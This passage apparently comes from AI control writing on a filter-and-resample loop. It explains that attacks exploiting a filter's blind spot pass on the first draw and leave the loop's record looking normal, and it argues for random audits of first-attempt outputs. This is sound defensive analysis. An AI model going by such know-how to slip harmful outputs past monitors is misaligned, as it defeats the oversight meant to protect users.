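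An attack that exploits a blind spot in the filter might not visibly change the loop's record. If the filter missed 80% of the harmful outputs, 80% of the attacker's requests would end at the first draw, and only about 4% would reach a third. Regular random audits of outputs released on the first attempt are therefore necessary even when the record looks normal.
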